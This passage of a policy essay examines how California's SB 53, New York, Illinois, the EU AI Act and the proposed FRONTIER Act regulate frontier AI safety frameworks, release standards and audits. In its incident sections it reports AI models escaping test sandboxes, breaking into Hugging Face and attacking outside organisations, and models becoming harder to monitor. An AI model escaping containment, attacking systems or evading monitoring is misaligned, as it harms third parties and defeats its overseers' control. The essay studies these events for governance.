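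OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. In OpenAI's reading, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal experts agreed.

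Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it had trouble showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged having no definitive test for this and relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It added safeguards against hacking because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, but it omitted safeguards against misbehaviour because its tests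 hadn't shown that the model was autonomous.

SB 53's good-faith exception would protect OpenAI's statement that it had followed its framework, if the company sincerely and reasonably believed that. The exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply. A company that honestly misreads its own framework can still break it, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. SB 53 has no special rule for ambiguous wording, and vague wording may be read in the company's favor.

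The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Under SB 53, the office can recover a penalty only by suing, so the public might not learn of an investigation until it files a case. For months, other companies can't tell whether a rival has escaped a penalty or will soon face one, which weakens the law's effect on them.

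Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". In his view, the law only requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and change it when the company no longer intends to follow it. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding one sentence about autonomy to its framework before the launch.

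### Two documents, one of them enforceable

A company can also avoid such disputes by giving the state a framework with fewer definite promises. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The first sentence of the policy's February 2026 version also describes it as voluntary. According to a later version, Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and will address other legal requirements in separate documents.

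Anthropic says the compliance framework covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, sets out a tiered system for assessing a model's abilities, and explains the company's approach to safeguards. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

This arrangement mattered almost immediately. On 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, the promise would have legally bound it until it changed the policy, and it would have had to publish a justification for the change. But since the promise was in a voluntary document, California could not have enforced it even before Anthropic dropped it. In December, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies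 couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Anthropic did publish its reasons for dropping the promise, but the law did not require it to.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document that it described as applying relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The two documents define similar levels of danger but differ in what happens when a model reaches one.

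| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | Its framework under California's law, and a summary of its framework for the EU |
| Models covered | Does not depend on a legal computing threshold | Models that meet the Californian or EU legal definitions |
| A model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended systems | "High": specified safeguards | "Tier 2": no specific safeguards |
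| A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself | "Critical": safeguards during development too | "Tier 3": no specific safeguards |

Instead of specific safeguards, the Frontier Governance Framework has a general rule. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI won't release the model until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. The rule is enforceable as part of a legal framework, but OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. It also decides whether a model has reached a tier, using "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To prove a breach of the rule, the Attorney General would more or less have to find a record of OpenAI's own staff judging the risk unacceptable before the model's release.

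The Midas Project's accusation would be hard to repeat under this document, which doesn't require any particular safeguard against misbehaviour at Tier 2 for hacking. The definition of that tier is almost the same as the definition of High that GPT-5.3-Codex may have met.

Some of the promises in the legal document are easier to check. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A missing record would be a clear breach. The duty to comply therefore works best for record-keeping, which a company can promise without limiting what it releases.

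The companies have some legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. The state wants to know about matters, such as incident reporting, that a policy on extreme risks may not cover, and European law has other requirements. A company may also want to set goals that it isn't sure it can reach. If every published goal became a legal duty, its lawyers would remove the difficult ones. As Coglianese and Lazer described, a company that must carry out whatever it writes has a reason to write less. With two documents, outsiders can at least see the ambitious version.

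The law also applies in part to the voluntary documents. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic can abandon a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time, but if it claimed to have met a goal it knew it had missed, the Attorney General could sue.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability in July 2026 when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, but it didn't require OpenAI to report this event, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The event fell outside the statute's four-part definition of such an incident.

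| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No; there was no sign of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No; the models were out of control, but nobody was hurt |
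| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguable |

As worded, the statute excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED itself notes that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment.

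The exclusion may therefore not have applied, but it is doubtful that the models "deceived" OpenAI. They exploited a flaw in its systems, which doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. An official would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might have reported the break-in to be safe, but a company that preferred to say nothing would have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting it.

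New York's law has the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is broader. According to Kodama and Chen, it has categories for death and other serious harm and a separate one for serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes how Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Other developers may have had such incidents and kept them private. With a legal duty to report, officials would have learned how often models escape. The public would have learned little more, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals once a year.

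On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls. On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks.

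The proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would cover an escaped model that steals another company's data, but perhaps not one that copies itself to a rented server or damages its own developer's systems. Calvin nevertheless welcomed the request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. The governor's office and the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, didn't respond to Politico's questions about it. OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. It later adopted much of this monitoring voluntarily, but it could still change its mind, and its competitors don't have to do the same.

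### The case for a flexible duty

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that a ban on lying about compliance gives enforcers a clear violation to look for, so they can concentrate on deliberate misconduct. Supporters of these laws don't expect them to settle whether a model is safe enough. An official who doesn't know how many dangerous requests a filter should let through can still find out that a company promised 1 in 1,000 and delivered 1 in 100. If a company now put xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty in the framework the law requires and released a model that scored 71.9%, the Attorney General would have a simple case.

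A published plan can also become evidence later. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions where possible and keep the redacted information for five years. After an accident, investigators could compare what the company knew with what it told the public. Managers who expect this comparison may be more careful about approving an optimistic summary.

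The other main argument is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing technical standards, because policymakers can't yet define the best ones. The changes to OpenAI's hacking tests support his view. OpenAI says it introduced a new kind of test in April 2025, rebuilt another in July, and added more scenarios to the first in August, November and the following February. A law that named the best tests available when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would have been out of date by the end of the year.

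However, the law could let companies choose their tests without letting them decide how much danger is acceptable. Gallagher compares this with accounting in the United States, where an independent board of experts, rather than the companies, writes the rules that auditors apply. A federal regulator supervises the board, which can revise the rules without waiting for Congress. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update the rules as technology advances. California gave its regulators little power to do so. Its Department of Technology only recommends, once a year, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers.

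There is little sign so far that SB 53 has changed what leading companies release. Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years, and the one public accusation against OpenAI concerned a model that was already on sale. The law mainly stops the most capable developers from breaking their modest promises without saying so. It may have more effect on companies that had published little before, or that would otherwise drop their existing precautions, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would have kept a precaution without the law.

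### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace both laws, and SB 53 says it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the main parts of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring the states from adding to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this plan, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic argued the same month that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*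 (2025) had already objected to using California's law as the national rule. It cited the state's own expert report, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example. Congress was still deadlocked in August, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a national law in early 2027, under a new Congress. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, New York's new office could lose its power to write stricter rules soon after getting it.

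## Can a law set the standard that a release must meet?

The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Neither ban took effect, and lawmakers settled for requiring developers to follow their own safety plans. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks. Under a code of practice, each company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and holds back any model that exceeds that level.

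### Two bans that never took effect

California's SB 1047 came first, introduced in February 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban also covered the company's own use of the model for anything except training, testing and complying with the law, so it would have applied to a model that staff used to write code months before release.

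OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the dangers of frontier models, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Other critics worried about models with published weights, because a developer can't control how other people use a downloaded copy. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

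In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred, and instead let courts judge a company's precautions after a disaster. Lawmakers made some of the changes it wanted, and in August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. None of this was really an objection to banning unreasonable risks. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power but leaves the release decision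 to the company.

New York's legislature passed its own ban in June 2025, as part of the original RAISE Act. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by Cooley. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own. Hinton and Bengio supported this bill too, and much of the industry opposed it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, as its first target.

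Governor Hochul signed the Act only on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments that removed the ban also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, as Cooley notes. After California settled for disclosure, only New York had the stricter rule, and companies could argue for a single standard across both states. No court had to apply either ban, so we can only guess at their effect on releases.

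### How a court would judge "unreasonable"

Neither bill gave a formula for an unreasonable risk, but American courts have long used the idea in negligence cases. They consider how likely a careful person would have thought the harm was, how bad it would be, and how much of a burden it would have been to prevent.

Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, and concluded that somebody should have been on board during working hours. Courts rarely calculate this, but they weigh the same three factors.

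Suppose a court applies Hand's test to Larkfield, the invented developer whose filter lets through 1 in 10 dangerous requests. Waiting 40 days for a better filter would cost the company $200 million. An attack that the better filter would have stopped might kill 1,000 people and cause $7 billion in economic damage. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the total loss would be about $20 billion. Releasing the model early would therefore be unreasonable if it raised the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $20 billion is $200 million.

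| Extra chance of an attack | Expected harm | Compared with the cost of waiting | Is the early release unreasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | One-tenth | No |
| 1 in 200 | $100 million | Half | No |
| 1 in 50 | $400 million | Double | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | $1 billion | Five times | Yes |

Nobody could say with confidence which row is right. Larkfield's tests show how often the filter leaks, but an expert would also have to guess how many people want to make such a weapon, how many of them would try this model, how many would get a useful answer, and how many would then succeed in a laboratory. If each of these four guesses could be three times too high, the final estimate could be 81 times too high, which is more than the 50-fold difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

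The result also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of waiting. If an attack would do ten times as much harm, an extra chance of just 1 in 1,000 is enough to justify the cost of waiting. A court might also count what customers lose by waiting, and under the proposed FRONTIER Act a model's benefits would likewise be weighed against its risks. If the delay costs customers another $300 million, the release is unreasonable only when the extra chance of an attack is above 2.5%, so a release that adds a 1 in 50 chance would no longer be unreasonable.

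Before a disaster, this uncertainty helps the company, because the Attorney General would have to prove that the risk was unreasonable and Larkfield could find a qualified expert who accepted the table's top row. After a disaster, people are more likely to judge the same risk unreasonable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), an experiment about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who had to decide in advance, 24% thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had then occurred thought the city had been negligent not to. Managers who expect a jury to reason like this may take more care than the table suggests they must, but only if they believe that a disaster could happen and that somebody would trace it to their model.

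SB 1047 also listed factors for courts to weigh, none of them conclusive, in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A judge can assess these factors more easily than the chance of a biological attack, but they also make it easy for judges to defer to untested procedures, as Krieger and colleagues found in discrimination cases.

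Comparing developers with one another also has a limit, since they may all be careless. Hand addressed this in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under an unreasonable-risk ban, a developer could not have defended a release merely by showing that its rivals' filters failed too.

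### What Europe requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The duty to assess and mitigate risks comes closest to a standard for release, but the Article doesn't specify how far a company must reduce a risk, and even an unreliable filter reduces it somewhat.

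The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with comments from developers, researchers and campaigners. Its fourth commitment, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a company must reach its decision:

1. The company defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It must do this for weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
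2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound. Its framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier requires.
3. It compares the model with these criteria and leaves a safety margin, since the model may improve after testing, the tests may miss some abilities and users may get around the safeguards.
4. It goes on developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

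Suppose Larkfield's criteria allow a filter to let through 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If its engineers think their test finds only a third of the leaks, a sensible margin would require a test result of about 1 in 300. Larkfield's result of 1 in 10 fails with or without that margin, so the company may not release the model until it has fixed the filter. The $200 million cost of waiting doesn't change this unless Larkfield wrote its criteria to take costs into account.

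The weakness is that Larkfield chose the number. CSET acknowledges that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but thinks that having to set criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is a little optimistic, because a company may update its framework. Still, the code guards against late changes better than SB 53 does. A company must settle its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model. Within five business days of any update, it must send an unredacted copy, with an explanation of what changed and why, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office should then have about a week to read the criteria before the release. Under SB 53's 30-day rule, officials might first see the change after the release.

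The code also requires every framework to be "state-of-the-art". If most developers can build a filter that lets through 1 in 100 dangerous requests, Larkfield would struggle to defend a limit of 1 in 10. But this standard is relative to the best current practice, which may still be too dangerous.

### Who can reject a company's criteria?

The code says that tiers and margins must be "appropriate". The Commission, through the AI Office, may conclude that a company's aren't, and that the company has therefore failed to comply with Article 55. The company can then challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

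But a company doesn't have to wait for an answer. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must first submit an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Larkfield could put its model on sale on 1 October and deliver the test results three weeks later.

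The report does give officials something to check. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, say what conditions would make them unacceptable, and explain how it made its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI's promise to keep such records, in the framework it wrote for California and the EU, closely follows this wording. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official who reads that a model failed to help with a virus can check the samples to see whether the testers asked it properly.

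The public sees much less. According to CSET, companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if a model may pose more risk than others already on the European market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. Researchers and competitors may never learn that a company's criteria are weak, so detecting the problem depends almost entirely on the AI Office.

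Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate. Signatories benefit from an assumption that following the code satisfies the Act. The Commission has also said that it will trust them more, while others can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

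Meta could in theory propose looser criteria than the code allows. However, officials would probably compare its method with the code, since they have no other detailed description of good practice. CSET suggests that the code will signal how much rigour the Commission expects from everybody.

### The AI Office's powers

Article 55 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could only talk to companies until it gained formal powers on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The table lists the AI Office's three main powers, based on Christoph's account.

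| Power | What the AI Office can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence of compliance | Whenever it needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary | When the company's information isn't enough, or the Act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
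| Require measures (Article 93) | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |

The Act uses the word "request" even for a recall, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company before requiring anything. If the company offers during these talks to change its practices, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This could turn a company's voluntary promise into a fixed rule. For example, if the Commission made a limit of 1 in 100 binding on Larkfield, the company could not simply edit it.

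The AI Office prefers to start with discussion rather than orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use formal powers where these are not enough. This makes sense because engineers will explain a half-finished test more openly to an official who isn't preparing a case against them, and a conversation during training can still lead to changes in the model. But outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue led a company to repair its filter or had no effect.

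The AI Office also has few staff. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, which a team of 38 might manage. But they warned that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes a systemic risk, unless the Commission raised the threshold.

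### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not contact every developer, because some had already been in close discussions with the Commission.

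She didn't describe any questions about whether a company's level of acceptable risk was too high. The Commission hasn't published its requests, so they may have covered this. But it is easier for an official to ask whether a server is secure than to argue that a company should accept less risk.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (both quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

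Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

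On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not publicly ordered either company to restrict or withdraw a model, or publicly rejected anyone's criteria for acceptable risk.

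A formal investigation would first have to settle whether the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers have doubted that it does. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code covers development more clearly, since its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development and to continue only if the risks are acceptable. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can enforce only the Act. If the lawyers are right, Europe's standard would apply to the release of a model but might not apply to the training run that made it dangerous.

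Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph's closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law taking effect for such platforms, but took almost two more years to impose a fine. By then a frontier developer would have replaced the model in question several times. But Christoph thinks the early investigations made other platforms take the law more seriously, even before any platform had paid a fine.

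The EU faces political pressure against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most of the developers that the AI Office might have to order to withdraw a model are also American.

### Is the science ready for a standard?

The main argument against a legal standard is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce one. A court could find Larkfield's early release clearly reasonable or clearly unreasonable, depending on which expert it believed. Even the EU's code states that the best ways of making models safe are still an "evolving challenge". Anthropic's long laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons gave ambiguous results.

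A badly chosen standard can also do harm. If a law limits how often a model may answer dangerous biology questions, a developer can comply by making the model refuse nearly all biology questions, including those from vaccine researchers. If the law names a particular test, companies will train their models to pass it.

But companies release models anyway, so somebody is already deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without a legal standard, Larkfield's managers choose the row of the table, with $200 million at stake. They know little more than a court would about how many people want to make a weapon. CSET cites assessments that found almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept, which left companies free to decide at the moment of release.

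Other regulators have set limits on risks they couldn't count directly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. Major nuclear accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. AI developers don't have data this reliable, because each new model behaves differently and some of the danger comes from people trying to cause harm. For now, a numerical limit on deaths per year would therefore give a false impression of precision.

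A law can instead assign the burden of proof for cases where the risk is uncertain. Suppose experts disagree about whether the extra risk from Larkfield's release is above or below 1%. The model goes on sale if the state has to prove that the risk is above 1%, but waits if Larkfield has to show that it is below. The two American bans put the burden on the state. The EU's code leans towards putting it on the company, which must justify in writing that the risks are acceptable and allow a margin for what it doesn't know.

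Companies have sometimes accepted a burden like this voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra, but only when it caused little delay. A company that writes its own criteria can avoid a heavier burden by choosing criteria it expects to meet.

The AI Office's power to reject those criteria therefore matters more than the promise in the code to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The office could use this power without a complete science of AI risk, because it receives unredacted frameworks from every signatory and can compare them. If one company accepts a leak of 1 in 10 while its rivals manage 1 in 100, the office can tell that company to catch up. Telling all of them that 1 in 100 is still too dangerous would be much harder.

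## Can outside auditors change a company's decision?

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its safety framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Suppose Larkfield's framework allows its filter to let through 1 in 10 dangerous requests, and the filter lets through exactly that many. A compliance auditor has to report that Larkfield followed its framework, but an adequacy assessor can report that the framework is far too weak.

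A company that expects only a compliance audit can prepare by promising very little. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework it wrote for California, because she believes the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with. Vague wording also makes an audit easier to pass. An auditor examining GPT-5.3-Codex would first have had to decide which safeguards OpenAI's framework required, and a sympathetic auditor could have accepted OpenAI's reading.

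Compliance audits can still catch simpler failures. An auditor with access to the test logs can find that a company skipped a test, ran it late or reported a result it never obtained, without waiting for the company to admit it.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Most of the law resembles California's and New York's. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an auditor once a year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any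 material deviations and recommends improvements.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out the framework. This part of the audit comes closest to judging quality, since an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible or its models are safe.

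The audit also isn't tied to any release. If Larkfield's audit takes place every March, the auditor will examine an October launch five months after the model went on sale. A bad report would give the Attorney General evidence for a fine, but too late for Larkfield to fix the filter before customers used the model.

State officials see less than the auditor. The company may remove trade secrets and security details before it publishes the report and sends it to the state. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. But the law exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

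OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the Illinois House passed it by 110 votes to 0. The technology industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection applies to a compliance audit mainly when the framework is vague, because checking whether a company ran a test it had promised to run takes little subjective judgement. The objection would be stronger against an adequacy assessment.

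New York's original RAISE Act also required a yearly audit. Cooley counts its removal among the governor's changes, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) attributes it to an earlier amendment. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026) to bring audits back.

His bill goes further than the Illinois law. The auditor would also identify parts of the framework that are too unclear to check, and compare the company's public statements with the audit's findings. Officials could inspect the unredacted report, and the auditor, instead of the company, would publish the summary. From 2029 companies could use only state-accredited auditors, and the state could temporarily bar auditors' staff from taking jobs at a developer. But this would still be a compliance audit, and the company would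 choose the auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require both kinds of check. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and there is no public sign that it has moved since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

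Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft in June. In that version, one licensed organisation would have both audited a company's compliance and assessed whether its safeguards were adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The July bill separates the two tasks and requires only the biggest companies to have their safeguards assessed.

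| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| Main question | Did the company comply with the law's framework and reporting rules? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
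| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who hires the reviewer | The company | The company | The company |
| Does the reviewer need a licence? | No | No | Yes, from the Commerce Department |

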